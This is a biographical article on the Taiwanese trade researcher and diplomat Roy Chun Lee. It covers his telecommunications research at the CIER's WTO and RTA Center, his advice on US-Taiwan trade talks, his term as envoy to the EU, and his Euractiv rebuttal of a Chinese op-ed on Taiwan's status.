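# Roy Chun Lee: his career and work in Taiwan's trade policy

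## Lee's education and posts, and the institutions he worked for

Roy Chun Lee (李淳) is a Taiwanese trade policy researcher and former diplomat. As of March 2026 he was an associate research fellow at the Taiwan WTO and RTA Center, a unit of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research (CIER), a Taipei think tank that does policy research for Taiwan's government. He trained in law and then in public policy. He was a deputy head of the Center from 2012 to 2023, then became deputy foreign minister. He was Taiwan's envoy to the European Union and Belgium from January 2024 until 2025.

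### Degrees and early work

Lee earned a bachelor of laws at Fu Jen Catholic University and a master of laws at National Chung Cheng University, both in Taiwan. He earned his doctorate in public policy at the Crawford School of Public Policy at the Australian National University (ANU). These details come from a biography that GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, posted for its 2023 forum, when Lee was deputy foreign minister. The biography has no dates for the degrees, but ANU's library dates his thesis on telecommunications regulation, *Network convergence and regulatory policy*, to 2006.

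His employment before 2012 is much less clear. The GLOBSEC biography lists no earlier job, so his publications are the main evidence. He and the economist Christopher Findlay published an article, *Telecommunications reform in Indonesia* (2005), and he was one of four authors of a book chapter, *Telecommunications* (2005). ANU's catalogue lists Findlay and another co-author under the university's College of Asia and the Pacific, but lists Lee with "no formal affiliation", which would fit a doctoral student. He later wrote a chapter on Taiwan's market, *Telecommunications in Chinese Taipei*, for Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes Taiwan.

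So Lee kept working on telecommunications policy, but his employer between the thesis and 2012 is unknown. He may already have been at the Center, since the biography gives 2012 only as the year he became deputy executive director.

### Why Taiwan needs trade specialists

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is where most of the world's economies agree on trade rules and argue over breaches. Its basic principle is that a member that offers a low tariff (a tax on imports) to one member must offer it to all. The main exception is a regional trade agreement (RTA), in which some economies give each other better terms than they give other WTO members. Despite the name, the partners can be on opposite sides of the world.

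Trade policy covers both tariffs and non-tariff measures, which are any other rules that affect trade. Two large groups of non-tariff measures are technical standards, such as safety requirements for electrical goods, and rules on food safety and animal and plant health. Trade officials call these TBT and SPS, after the initials of the WTO agreements that cover them. Trade in services such as finance or telecommunications usually involves nothing that can be taxed at the port, and the barriers are mostly regulations, such as rules on who may hold a licence or how much of a company a foreigner may own. Much of trade policy is therefore legal work, which helps explain how someone with Lee's degrees came to do it.

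Taiwan joined the WTO on 1 January 2002. The WTO admits customs territories that run their own trade policy as well as states, so Taiwan could join even though China claims it as its territory and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It joined under the name Chinese Taipei, the Taipei Times notes. Membership gives Taiwan a seat, which it lacks in most international organisations. Wang Mei-hua, then vice minister of economic affairs, told other members in Geneva, "It is crucial for us that the WTO remains the central pillar", according to Taiwan Today's *Taiwan reaffirms commitment to rules-based multilateral trade at WTO review* (2018).

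*An entity sui generis in the WTO*, a legal study of Taiwan's membership, describes Taiwan as the only major trading partner in East Asia left out of the RTA talks between the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN and China, Japan and South Korea. It expects this exclusion to cause trade diversion. If Japan drops its tariff on a Korean component but keeps it on the identical Taiwanese one, buyers have a reason to switch to the Korean one even if the Taiwanese firm produces it more cheaply. Every new agreement among Taiwan's neighbours can divert trade in this way, and the study concludes that exclusion makes Taiwan's WTO membership "much less useful". It acknowledges that economists dispute how large trade diversion is in practice.

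Taiwan has few trade agreements. In mid-2011 it had free trade agreements with Panama, Guatemala, Nicaragua, El Salvador and Honduras, none of them a large customer, and a 2010 framework agreement with China. It added agreements with New Zealand and Singapore in 2013. Taiwan is not in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, the 15-member Asian agreement that took effect in January 2022. John Deng, Taiwan's chief trade representative from 2016 to 2024, reached deals with the United States, Britain and Canada, but none was a conventional free trade agreement with tariff cuts. Stanford's *John Chen-Chung Deng* lists all three among his notable agreements.

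One result is that Taiwan has had little practice at negotiating trade agreements. Lee (2026) writes in *Implications of the U.S. Tariff Policy on Global Economics and Taiwan's Response* that Japan and South Korea came to their recent tariff talks with Washington knowing far more about negotiating, because they had bargained with the United States over free trade before, while Taiwan "never had such luxury". A government with so little practice has to get some of its expertise from people who study agreements rather than from people who have negotiated many of them. Taiwan set up an institution for this soon after it joined the WTO.

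### CIER and the Center

CIER is the older of the two bodies by more than twenty years. Chen (1990), in *Economics In Depth*, traces its origins to January 1979, when the United States broke off formal diplomatic relations with Taipei. Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, wanted economic advice for the uncertain period ahead and told its planning council to design a research body. The planners first proposed an Overseas Institute to study the economy of mainland China, then widened the remit to include Taiwan and the world economy. CIER opened in July 1981.

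Most of CIER's founding money was public. Chen gives a budget of US$38.5 million, of which roughly US$35 million came from the government and the Sino-American Fund for Economic and Social Development, and the rest from private companies. On Think Tanks' *Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research* lists an endowment of around NT$1 billion. The two sums are about equal at the exchange rate of early 1990, about NT$26 to the US dollar, so Chen's "budget" was most likely the endowment rather than a year's spending. CIER is funded by income from the endowment and fees for research that government bodies and businesses commission.

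CIER is legally a separate non-profit corporation. Legislators objected at the time, asking whether the government should pay for a body it would not control. Officials replied that a corporation could work faster than a ministry and hire better people. It is harder to say how independent the research is in practice. CIER's president in 1990, Tsiang Sho-chieh, told Chen that the founders had set it up as "an advisory body to the government" and that it published everything except the work it did for the government. Hsueh Li-min, a vice director at the institution, complained that officials kept treating studies as secret, "especially when [the government] is not satisfied with them". These accounts are old, and practice may have changed since. If it hasn't changed much, some of what a CIER researcher like Lee wrote for the government was never made public, and his published papers are an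 incomplete sample of his work.

CIER's staff also speak in public, often on trade. When the United States announced new tariffs in July 2026, its president, Lien Hsien-ming, said that Taiwan should not hope to use the upheaval to get a better rate than it had already negotiated, as CNA's *美301調查出爐 中經院：估最終關稅與對等關稅差距不大* (2026) reported. (CNA is Taiwan's Central News Agency.)

The Center opened inside CIER on 8 September 2003, about twenty months after Taiwan joined the WTO. According to the Taiwan WTO&RTA Center's own account, the government wanted one place for research, training and documents because WTO business involved many departments. The Center calls itself "customer-driven", and its customer is the state. It prepares background material for agencies, helped the government take part in the WTO's Doha trade negotiations, and brings in outside researchers for particular projects. For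 the public, it has run or co-hosted more than 20 training programmes a year since 2004. It also keeps a library with around 150,000 WTO documents and sends a weekly electronic newsletter to more than 15,000 subscribers.

The Center does not name the ministries it serves. The Ministry of Economic Affairs is probably one of them, since its vice minister spoke for Taiwan at the WTO's 2018 review of the island's trade policy. There is firmer evidence for a smaller agency, the Directorate General of Telecommunications. According to the schedule of the March 2005 *National Seminar on WTO Trade in Telecom Services in Taiwan* (2005), the Directorate General provided the venue and lunch, and the Center provided dinner and a city tour. The sessions covered licensing, interconnection between networks and the state of the Doha talks on telecommunications. Telecommunications was Lee's field at the time,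 but nothing in the schedule connects him with the event.

### Deputy executive director, 2012 to 2023

Sources give different titles for Lee's job at the Center. GLOBSEC lists him as "Deputy Executive Director" from 2012 to 2023. Focus Taiwan, CNA's English service, called him "senior deputy CEO" in January 2022, in *As RCEP comes into force, scholar says the impact on Taiwan likely* (2022), and "senior deputy executive director" a year later.

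The difference between "CEO" and "executive director" probably comes from translation, since 執行長, the usual Chinese title for the head of such an organisation, can be rendered as either. "Senior", however, suggests that he ranked above at least one other deputy by 2022, though no source explains the distinction or says when he gained it. He was a deputy in every version of the title. He helped to run the Center and often spoke to the press on trade, but someone else headed it.

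In the same years, he also advised the government on trade negotiations and attended WTO and APEC meetings as an expert sent from Taipei. From 2018 to 2020, he sat on an advisory committee of the Mainland Affairs Council, the cabinet body for relations with China.

### Deputy minister, envoy and researcher again

On 30 January 2023, the incoming cabinet's spokesman named Lee deputy foreign minister. Lee replaced Tsai Ming-yen, who moved to the National Security Bureau. The previous cabinet had resigned after the ruling Democratic Progressive Party lost badly in local elections in November 2022. The new premier, Chen Chien-jen, chose a mix of party figures and academics, including Lee, and the new cabinet took office on 31 January.

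Focus Taiwan's *Full Cabinet lineup settled with appointment of academics, DPP cadres* (2023) introduced him as a "trade liberalization policy, WTO, services trade and regional integration professor". The Taipei Times called him a "professor and researcher". The title of professor looks like a mistake, or at best a courtesy, because the GLOBSEC biography mentions no university post and CIER is not a university. The biography's list of his specialties matches the fields in Focus Taiwan's description almost word for word, except that it also includes non-tariff measures. Most likely, a reporter working from an official CV turned his fields of work into a professorship, though he may have taught part-time somewhere.

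On 29 November 2023, ten months after Lee joined the foreign ministry, President Tsai Ing-wen's office named him head of the Taipei Representative Office in the EU and Belgium. He was to take over from Alexander Yui, whom Tsai was sending to Washington. Taiwan's representative there, Hsiao Bi-khim, had resigned to run for vice president. The EU has no official relations with Taiwan, so Taiwan's envoys there do not formally use the title "ambassador" (Blanchard, 2023). Blanchard, writing for Reuters, called Lee "a rising diplomatic star".

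The Presidential Office instead described him as an expert in international economics, according to Taiwan Today's *President Tsai appoints new envoys to EU, US* (2023). This is fairer than "professor", because he had spent over a decade at an economics institute and had published with economists. But none of his degrees is in economics. He came to trade through law and regulation, so "specialist in trade rules" is more accurate than "economist".

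Moving between research and diplomacy is not unusual in Taiwanese trade policy. Cyrus Chu, an economist who chaired CIER's board from 2008 to 2011, later represented Taiwan at the WTO. So did Chang-fa Lo, a trade law professor who, like Lee, took his first degree at Fu Jen.

Lee took up the Brussels post in January 2024. In July 2025 the Taipei Times, citing an unnamed source, reported that Shieh Jhy-wey, Taiwan's long-serving representative in Germany, would replace him. The source did not say what Lee would do next. Taiwan News, citing CNA, reported that Lee would leave in August and that the foreign ministry had made no announcement. Both articles described a plan, so the exact date of his departure and what he did over the following months are uncertain.

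He was back at the Center by 12 March 2026, when the Prospect Foundation, a Taipei institute that studies relations with China, published his paper on US tariffs. The byline listed him as an associate research fellow. In 1990 this was the middle of CIER's three research ranks, and everyone who held it had a doctorate. If the ranks still work that way, he returned as an established researcher, but the byline doesn't include his old management title.

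## Research on telecommunications and services trade

Nearly all of Lee's known academic work is on telecommunications. Most of it deals with a problem many governments faced in the 1990s and 2000s, when former telephone monopolies still had most of the customers years after governments had ended their monopolies by law.

Lee, Ure and Lee wrote *Quantifying the Impacts of Structural Reforms in Telecommunications Markets in APEC Economies*, a chapter in a study that APEC published in 2011. They conclude that a licence to compete is not enough without rules that restrain the established phone company. That company already has a network of wires into people's homes, which taxpayers often helped to pay for, while a rival has to build its own and can't recover the cost if it fails. The rival also needs interconnection, the link that lets its customers call people on the old network, and the established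 company can charge so much for it that the rival makes no money. The byline lists Roy Chun Lee as an associate research fellow at the Center, where he became one of the deputy heads in 2012.

### The thesis and convergence

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Network convergence and regulatory policy* (2006), is about the merging of networks that once carried phone calls, television and internet traffic separately. All three now travel as the same kind of data over the same lines, so laws written for separate industries fit badly. ANU's library files the thesis under network management and network performance, which suggests it had a technical side as well as a legal one.

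Lee's chapter on Taiwan, from the same APEC study, gives two examples of the problem. They suggest how he thought about convergence a few years after the thesis, but they are not evidence from the thesis itself. In 2006 Chunghwa Telecom, the former state monopoly, began to offer television over its broadband network. It couldn't get a cable television licence, because the law divided Taiwan into 52 service areas and each licence covered only one, while Chunghwa's network covered the whole island. The regulator worked around this restriction by creating a new category, the "telecom multimedia platform service".

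Mobile television was harder to classify. If it counted as broadcasting, the Broadcasting Act's ban on foreign investment would shut out every existing mobile operator, since all of them had foreign shareholders. A rule on television station ownership could thus have unintentionally blocked foreign investment in a new phone service. The question was still open in August 2010.

Lee also argued that regulators should look for bottlenecks in content as well as in networks. In field interviews he heard that programme distributors owned by cable companies were refusing to supply the phone companies' new television services. Most of the refusals resulted from disagreements over price and terms, and interviews can't establish whether the cable companies were also trying to keep out competition. But he had found a gap in the law, as Taiwan's cable television rules, unlike its telecommunications act,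 had no specific provisions against such conduct.

### Indonesia's two rounds of reform

Lee and Findlay studied why reform in Indonesia had achieved less than its planners hoped. Their 2005 article, a case study, compares two rounds of reform.

In the first round of reform, from 1989, private companies could invest in fixed telephone lines through contracts with the state. *Telecommunications Reforms In ASEAN Countries* (Harsasto 2005) describes the main scheme, in which the state company, PT Telkom, recruited international firms to build and run networks in five of its seven regions. The firms were to build 2 million lines, and Telkom another 3 million. Such contracts bring in money and engineers, but they do not by themselves give customers a choice of company. Lee and Findlay judged that the contracts were only a short-term answer to a lack of capacity, and that this round of reform had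 failed.

The second round, which began in 1999, created a duopoly in fixed lines and added rules to protect competition. Lee and Findlay preferred this approach, but found that the government still limited entry, interconnection remained a problem, and some regions had far better networks than others. At the end of 2001, Indonesia had about 3 fixed lines per 100 people nationwide, while Jakarta had 26.

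A study of one country cannot easily separate the effect of a policy from other events at the time. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 fell between the two rounds and would have hurt private investors under almost any contract. Lumanto and Kosuge (2005) offer a rival explanation in *Telecommunications reform*, which concluded that results in the same market depended mostly on how well the institutions worked, rather than on the choice of privatisation, competition or a new regulator. Lee and Findlay also wanted a sound regulatory regime, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis. Later events fit Lumanto and Kosuge's view fairly well. *Industrial Convergence and Communication Policy Reform in Indonesia*, a University of Sydney thesis, found that neither the government nor parliament was committed to a single independent regulator for communications.

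Most Indonesians who got a phone in those years got a mobile one. By 2008 the country had 62 mobile subscriptions per 100 people and only 13 fixed lines. The weak fixed network still mattered for the internet, since Indonesia had fewer than 0.2 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people.

### How GATS commitments work

The WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) handles regulatory barriers through each member's schedule, a list of its commitments.

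1. The member lists the sectors in which it is willing to promise access. If it leaves a sector out, it promises no access there.
2. For each listed sector, it writes down the limits it wants to keep. Some are limits on market access, such as a cap on the number of licences or on foreign ownership. Others are limits on national treatment, the principle that foreign suppliers get terms at least as good as local ones.
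3. It does this separately for each way of supplying the service, for example across the border or through a local subsidiary. "None" in the schedule means no limits, and "unbound" means no promise.
4. What it has written is now binding, but only as a minimum. The member can be more open than its schedule whenever it likes, and can later go back to the minimum. To go below it, the member has to negotiate compensation with the members affected, or risk a dispute.

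In telecommunications the local subsidiary matters most, because somebody has to own the network. Malaysia's policy on foreign ownership was more open than its WTO commitment. In the WTO's telecommunications talks of the 1990s, it committed to let foreigners buy up to 30% of an existing operator. By 2009, according to Lee and colleagues, it allowed 49%, still only through shares in existing operators. Malaysia could therefore have cut the limit back to 30%, but no lower, without breaking its commitment.

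In *Unilateral liberalisation and WTO GATS commitments*, Alam, Yusuf and Coghill (2010) cite Lee's work on Indonesia and use observations and interviews to examine why a government would promise less at the WTO than it already allows. They found that domestic reforms gave governments a basis for WTO promises, but that the two still differed, depending on a government's aims, its enthusiasm for reform and local sensitivities.

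Low and Mattoo (1997), in *Reform in Basic Telecommunications and the WTO Negotiations*, noted that Asian governments made commitments on telecommunications even though they weren't seeking export markets in return. Taiwan did so partly because of outside pressure. Lee writes that while Taiwan was negotiating to join the WTO, the United States and the European Union asked for a clear timetable for opening the market. Taiwan opened mobile services to competition in 1997 and issued three new fixed-line licences in 2001, just before it became a member.

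Taiwan also added to its schedule the Reference Paper, a set of WTO principles for regulating telecommunications that deals directly with the problem of the old monopoly. A member that adopts it must make its main operator offer interconnection at cost-based prices, keep the regulator separate from the phone companies, and act against anti-competitive conduct. Other members can enforce these commitments. CUTS's *The Mexico Telecoms Case* (2023) covers the first WTO dispute about services alone, in which the United States won a ruling in 2004 that Mexico's interconnection charges broke its commitments.

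### Measuring the effect of reform

Lee and his co-authors used the Reference Paper as a benchmark in the APEC chapter. They examined whether economies with more open markets and better rules had more phone and broadband subscribers. Their data covered APEC's 21 members and came mostly from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for the sector.

They first turned each member's policies in 2009 into two scores from 0 (fully open, or all the rules in place) to 1 (closed, or no rules). The score for entry gives 30% of the weight to fixed-line licences, 30% to mobile licences and 40% to limits on foreign ownership. The score for regulation gives 20% each to competition rules, interconnection, an independent regulator, access to the old company's facilities, and number portability, which lets customers keep their phone number when they switch companies. They then estimated this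 equation, with one policy score at a time:

subscribers per 100 people = a + b × policy score + c × income + d × income² + e × density

Income is GDP per person. Density is household density, except in the mobile equations, which use a population measure. The number of interest, *b*, is the difference in subscribers between an economy that scores 1 and a similar one that scores 0. Standard errors are in brackets.

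| Service | *b* for entry | *b* for regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | −10.6 (12.0) | −18.8 (10.9) |
| Mobile | −9.8 (22.1) | −0.04 (21.9) |
| Fixed broadband | −13.5 (5.9) | −18.0 (4.8) |

Only the broadband results are statistically significant, and they are large. An economy with none of the rules would have 18 fewer broadband subscriptions per 100 people than one with all of them, when the APEC average in 2008 was about 13. Lee and colleagues suggest that phone markets had been open for so long by 2009 that technology and demand mattered more than policy. Broadband was newer, and companies were still deciding whether to invest in it, so they cared more about the rules.

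This explanation is plausible, but the fixed-line result is weak evidence for it. The estimate for regulation is slightly larger for fixed-line than for broadband, only less precise, and with 21 economies a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. The paper also argues that the broadband result for both scores combined, −17.2, shows the value of reforming everything together. The results don't support this, because regulation alone has a larger coefficient and explains more of the variation.

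Data from a single year can't show that better rules caused more broadband, because well-run economies may have both for other reasons. Lim and Chen (2012), in *The impact of trade liberalization in telecommunications services*, used a system of four equations for APEC economies to account for the link between national income and telecommunications infrastructure. They found that the effects of opening the market depended on country risk.

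The most serious weakness is that the scores measure rules on paper. Taiwan got a perfect 0 for regulation, yet Lee's own chapter on Taiwan describes a market in which Chunghwa had almost 98% of local telephone subscribers in 2009. A 2006 rule was supposed to let rivals rent Chunghwa's copper lines into homes, but the companies couldn't agree on prices or terms, and by 2009 rivals had rented little more than 200 lines. That same year, during a dispute over charges, Chunghwa cut its connections with other internet providers to 75% of normal speed. The regulator had to step in, and normal service returned about a week later. The chapter is a better guide than the index to how competition worked in Taiwan. The index also can't show the value of an independent regulator, since all 21 economies got the same score on that measure.

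The data also contain mistakes. The index scores Viet Nam as if foreigners could own 49% of a phone company, while the chapter's table of investment limits lists foreign investment in fixed lines there as "not allowed". Korea's total for entry is 0, although its component scores add up to about 0.24. Korea had the most broadband subscriptions per person in APEC, so if the equations used that 0, they probably overstated how much openness helped. The equations are worth rerunning with corrected scores before anyone relies on the exact numbers.

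Lee's chapter also gives no monetary estimate of its own for the benefits of reform. APEC (2011) publicised the wider study with a figure of US$175 billion a year in benefits from reforms in energy, transport and telecommunications. That figure probably comes from *Modelling the Benefits of Structural Reforms in APEC Economies*, in which Dee's model focused on transport and energy.

Lee cites a 2003 CIER study commissioned by Taiwan's telecommunications regulator, which estimated that lower mobile prices were worth NT$222.4 billion to consumers between 1998 and 2003. Lee's chapter gives this as US$71.1 billion, but the decimal point is misplaced and the correct figure is about US$7.1 billion.

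### After the APEC study

In November 2010 Lee published an article on retail price regulation in *The Taiwan Law Review*. Taiwan imposed extra duties on phone companies that it classed as dominant, partly on the test of a market share above 25%. From 2007 all three companies running second-generation mobile networks met the definition. Lee criticised this outcome because rules meant to restrain stronger companies for the benefit of weaker ones now applied to all of them.

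His later academic work is harder to trace. GLOBSEC listed non-tariff measures among his specialties in 2023, but his known early studies barely cover product standards or food safety, and they predate most of the debate on digital trade.

Services rules have changed a good deal since then, mostly through RTAs. *Preferential Frontiers in Services Trade Governance* (Roy and Sauvé) describes advances in these agreements on digital trade, investment and government procurement. In December 2021, a group of WTO members agreed on a new Reference Paper, which covers domestic regulation of services in general but adds no commitments on market access or national treatment. Taiwan has few RTAs, so its service companies still depend heavily on the older GATS commitments when they go abroad.

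## Advising and serving Taiwan's government

Lee advised Taiwan's government from outside for about a decade before he joined it in 2023. For much of that work, only job descriptions are available. GLOBSEC lists him as a policy adviser on trade negotiations, without naming a negotiation, and as a "capital-based expert" for WTO and APEC meetings from 2012 to 2023. Most WTO members keep a permanent mission in Geneva, and a capital-based expert supports the delegates from home, mostly with analysis, and sometimes travels to join them. Lee also sat on the Mainland Affairs Council's advisory committee from 2018 to 2020, but what he told the Council about China is unknown.

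### Advice on paper

Lee attended a two-day APEC workshop in Hanoi in July 2019, according to *出席「APEC 服務貿易法規環境衡量指標(APEC Index)先導計畫研討會」出國報告書* (卓, 2019), a trip report by an official at Taiwan's Bureau of Foreign Trade. The United States paid for the workshop, which taught participants from 12 economies to use an OECD index of how much each country's rules restrict trade in services. Lee had helped to build a similar index for telecommunications in 2011.

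*因應疫後數位轉型與全球經貿秩序重塑之臺灣策略研析* (鄭, 李 and colleagues, 2021) is the best record of his advice. It is the full report of a 2021 project for the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning body. Cheng Yun-Hsing (鄭昀欣) led the project, and Lee (李淳) was one of two co-leaders. For NT$920,000, or about US$33,000, CIER supplied 15 briefings on subjects such as the EU's planned carbon border charge and the American review of supply chains, and answered three further requests as they came up. The cover carries a notice that the contents are for the Council's reference only, but the Council has put the study online, so at least some of CIER's government work becomes public.

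Cheng, Lee and their colleagues told the government that the American and European supply-chain reviews covered Taiwan as a risk, as well as China, because the world relied so heavily on logic chips (the kind that process data) made on the island. They wanted officials to check whether other Taiwanese industries posed the same risk. They also expected production for local markets to replace much of the production concentrated in a few places. Companies that had to build plants in the West would need the same treatment as local firms there, and small suppliers that followed them abroad would need help with staff, finance and regulations.

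One of the study's forecasts, that Taiwan had a very good chance of joining the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework (IPEF), was wrong. President Biden had just proposed IPEF as a plan for regional cooperation on matters such as supply chains and digital trade. The study based its forecast on Taiwan's indispensable role in supply chains and Washington's support for its participation in international bodies. *台美經貿合作展望及挑戰* (Lee, 2022), the slides for a talk that March, still listed Taiwan among the potential members, but the United States left Taiwan out of IPEF two months later.

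Lee worked on several other studies with recommendations for the government, though the Center's summaries do not name a client. Lee, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *A Study on Recent Key Trade Issues for OECD*, suggested that Taiwan use its position in the chip industry to seek a place in international groups on rare earths, which its chip and display makers need. They also suggested looking into grants for small firms that have to trace the minerals in their products. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *US Economic and Trade Policies*, expected Biden to continue Trump's confrontation with China over technology, perhaps with adjustments, and advised the government to spend more on relations with India. The forecast about Biden held up, since by the end of 2021, the National Development Council study found that he had kept most of Trump's China policies and tightened some.

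*Economic Recovery and Growth in the Post-pandemic Era* (Lee, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to the work of a capital-based expert, because it suggests positions for Taiwan to take in future WTO and APEC discussions. Lee also co-wrote a study on blockchain and trade that the Taiwan WTO&RTA Center connects with APEC's plan for the digital economy. It is much harder to know whether officials followed any of this advice.

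### The 2023 agreement with the United States

After leaving Taiwan out of IPEF, Washington offered it separate talks. The US-Taiwan Initiative on 21st-Century Trade started in June 2022, according to *United States and Taiwan Announce the Launch of the U.S.-Taiwan Initiative*, from the American Institute in Taiwan, Washington's unofficial embassy in Taipei. John Deng led the talks for Taiwan, while Lee was still at the Center.

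According to the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP, 民主進步黨), the main opposition party, the Kuomintang (KMT), immediately complained that the initiative lacked substance. The DPP replied that the two sides had named 11 specific topics for negotiation, and it cited industry groups and scholars who approved. One of them was Lee, who eight months later was a deputy minister in the DPP government. He thought that the topics were comparable to those in talks with the EU and Britain, and that Washington now regarded Taiwan as a "trade ally".

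From then until he left Brussels, Lee spoke for the government, so his public statements are evidence of its policy and only sometimes of his own opinions. His own view of this agreement probably matched the government's. In slides from March 2022, he had argued that Taiwan was a suitable partner for a US free trade agreement, although it still had to deal with disputes over meat, cars, finance and drug patents. The bigger obstacle was in Washington, where the US Trade Representative had no interest in a free trade agreement with anyone and the law that let Congress vote on such agreements without amending them had expired. He therefore proposed "building block" agreements (堆積木) for the short term, with a free trade agreement as the goal.

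The two sides signed the first agreement under the initiative on 1 June 2023. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) described its five chapters:

- On customs, traders can submit forms and pay duties electronically.
- On regulation, each side consults the public about draft rules, and a joint committee monitors whether it does so.
- On services, regulators must be independent of the industry they oversee, tell applicants what a licence requires, and decide within a reasonable time.
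- On corruption, both sides commit to measures against bribery and money laundering, and to protection for whistleblowers.
- On small businesses, they promise training, trade missions and better information about each other's markets.

The agreement cut no tariffs, as Taiwan News pointed out when it was signed on 1 June.

A week after the signing, Lee made the government's case in an interview reported by the Taipei Times. He called the agreement the "big breakthrough" of the past two decades in economic relations with the United States. He said it had the structure of a typical free trade agreement and that the two sides could add to it. Pressure from China made it hard for Taiwan to sign trade deals with countries that did not recognise it, he said, and he hoped others would now follow the American example. He said the next step would be an agreement to stop both governments from taxing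 the same income.

Comparing the agreement to a free trade agreement overstates what it does. WTO rules require a free trade agreement to remove duties on substantially all trade between its members, and this agreement removed none. Its services chapter covers much the same subjects as the WTO's 2021 Reference Paper on domestic regulation. Under the chapter, a Taiwanese company should have its licence applications considered fairly, but it gains no right to enter a market closed to foreigners.

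Lee partly conceded the point about substance, saying that the benefits might not be obvious in the short term and would be hard to quantify. But he said three new committees, on trade facilitation, small businesses and regulatory practices, would discuss more than the two sides' older trade forum, which had concentrated on removing particular obstacles. Deng made a more political argument, calling the agreement "a strong signal of continued U.S. support" in AmCham Taiwan's *U.S. and Taiwan Pen First Agreement under the U.S.-Taiwan Initiative* (2023). President Tsai called it the most comprehensive trade agreement with the United States since 1979, according to the Presidential Office's *Taiwan and US sign first agreement under 21st century trade initiative*. That is probably true, but the two sides had made few other trade agreements in that time.

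Like Lee, the outside assessment *Taiwan-US trade deal brings long-sought FTA closer* (2023) described the deal as a step towards a free trade agreement. It also predicted that a KMT government would keep pursuing one. So both parties wanted better access to the American market, but they disagreed over whether this deal did much to achieve it.

Later events gave Lee's argument only limited support. Britain and Canada signed agreements with Taiwan later in 2023, but nothing shows that the American one was the reason. The first American agreement did not take effect until December 2024, when, according to USTR, the two sides were still negotiating a second one on subjects including labour, the environment and agriculture. They dealt with tariffs in a separate deal, the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade of February 2026. Deng was the chief negotiator of the first agreement, and Lee's only documented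 role was explaining it to the public.

### What Taiwan wanted from Brussels

Lee went to Brussels as deputy minister in 2023, before he was posted there, and told an audience at the European Parliament that a bilateral investment agreement was "top of our agenda". He hinted that it could bring more investment in chips. (Such agreements usually protect investors from unfair treatment, such as seizure of their property without compensation.) EU officials turned him down that week. Bermingham reported in *EU tells Taiwan to forget about a bilateral investment pact* that they said there was no economic reason for an agreement because investors in Taiwan already had stable conditions. Privately, they were also reluctant to anger Beijing.

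This was an old disagreement. The Taipei Times reported in June 2023 that the EU had put Taiwan on a list of possible partners for an investment deal in 2015 but had held no talks on it since. The European Parliament was friendlier. In 2021 it adopted its first separate report on Taiwan, which Global Taiwan Institute's *Opportunities for Strengthening EU-Taiwan Relations* (2025) describes as a call for a comprehensive partnership within the EU's One China policy. But the European Commission negotiates such agreements, and the Parliament's resolutions do not bind it.

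Taiwan's best leverage was the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, which several European governments wanted to attract. But TSMC didn't need an agreement, and it announced a plant in Dresden in August 2023 without one. Taiwanese investment in the EU nearly tripled between 2020 and 2024 and reached €14 billion by June 2025, according to the European Commission's *EU and Taiwan hold fourth Trade and Investment Dialogue* (2025). An agreement might have brought in more, but this growth made it easy for the Commission to refuse one.

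In an interview with the Dutch broadcaster NOS, which he recorded as deputy minister in December 2023, Lee made a broader case for supporting Taiwan (Taiwan Today, *Taiwan Rep. to the EU gives interview to Dutch's NOS*, 2024). He said Taiwan made over 90% of the world's high-end chips, but competition for TSMC's plants would spread production more widely. However much China spent, he said, it could not win the trust that Taiwan's customers had in Taiwan. He thought a Chinese attack unlikely at the time because Beijing had economic and social problems at home, and he urged democracies to raise the penalties for an invasion. He also said that freedom and democracy, not only chips, deterred China from attacking. The economic argument is easier to defend, since a blockade would hurt European factories that use Taiwanese chips whatever their governments think of democracy.

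When Lee moved to Brussels in January 2024, he spoke modestly about his time as deputy minister. Table.Media's *Roy Chun Lee* (2024) quotes him as saying "I alone cannot change the world". He said he had tried to get the foreign ministry to think less conventionally. The government made a bolder request in November 2024, when President Lai Ching-te called for an economic partnership agreement with the EU, which normally covers trade as well as investment, according to the Presidential Office's *President Lai attends 2024 EU Investment Forum* (2024). Lai repeated the request in May 2025, according to the Presidential Office's *President Lai attends 2025 Europe Day Dinner* (2025). The Presidential Office's *President Lai attends 2026 EU Investment Forum* (2026) shows that in September 2026, about a year after Lee's departure, Lai was still hoping for agreements on investment and double taxation.

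Taiwan and the EU had already raised their annual trade dialogue to ministerial level before Lee's posting. At the December 2024 meeting, they welcomed an understanding on offshore wind that settled a WTO dispute over Taiwan's auctions, according to the European Commission's *EU and Taiwan hold third Trade and Investment Dialogue* (2024). The EU had brought the dispute, so the settlement was at least as much a European success as a Taiwanese one. The EU also complained about barriers to its farm exports, and did so again a year later, after Lee had left his post. The agenda for that later meeting included semiconductor supply chains and more expert meetings on economic security.

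How much he contributed to any of this is unclear. He deserves little blame for the lack of an investment agreement, because the EU had avoided talks on one for more than eight years before he arrived.

### The exchange on Euractiv

Lee also argued Taiwan's case in Euractiv, a news site that covers EU politics. In March 2024 he wrote there about China's decision to activate three air routes in the Taiwan Strait without consulting Taipei. According to *Ambassador Lee pens op-ed in Euractiv warning international community*, from the Taipei Representative Office in the EU and Belgium, he argued that China was changing the status quo in small steps and that Taiwan needed to take part in the UN's civil aviation body.

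The sharper exchange began on 11 July 2025, when Euractiv ran an article titled "Taiwan, inseparable from China under international law", which it labelled as advertiser content from China's mission to the EU. The byline was Xin Ping, a pen name that China's state news agency uses, according to Lingua Sinica's *Euractiv Runs External Propaganda from China's MFA*. The article relied on UN Resolution 2758, which gave China's seat at the UN to the People's Republic of China (PRC) in 1971, and on the Allies' Cairo and Potsdam declarations from the Second World War, which called for Japan to return Taiwan to China. Xin Ping argued that Resolution 2758 had settled China's sovereignty over Taiwan beyond debate.

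Lee's reply appeared in Euractiv later that month. His office presented it as "Taiwan's perspective", so it was as much a government statement as the Chinese article was. Lee wrote that Taiwan had never belonged to the PRC, "not even for a single day". His main legal point, as reported by the Taipei Times, was that Resolution 2758 has only about 150 words and does not contain the word "Taiwan". He took this point from a speech by the European commissioner Nicolas Schmit. Lee also argued that Taiwan was already a sovereign state in fact and did not need UN membership to prove it.

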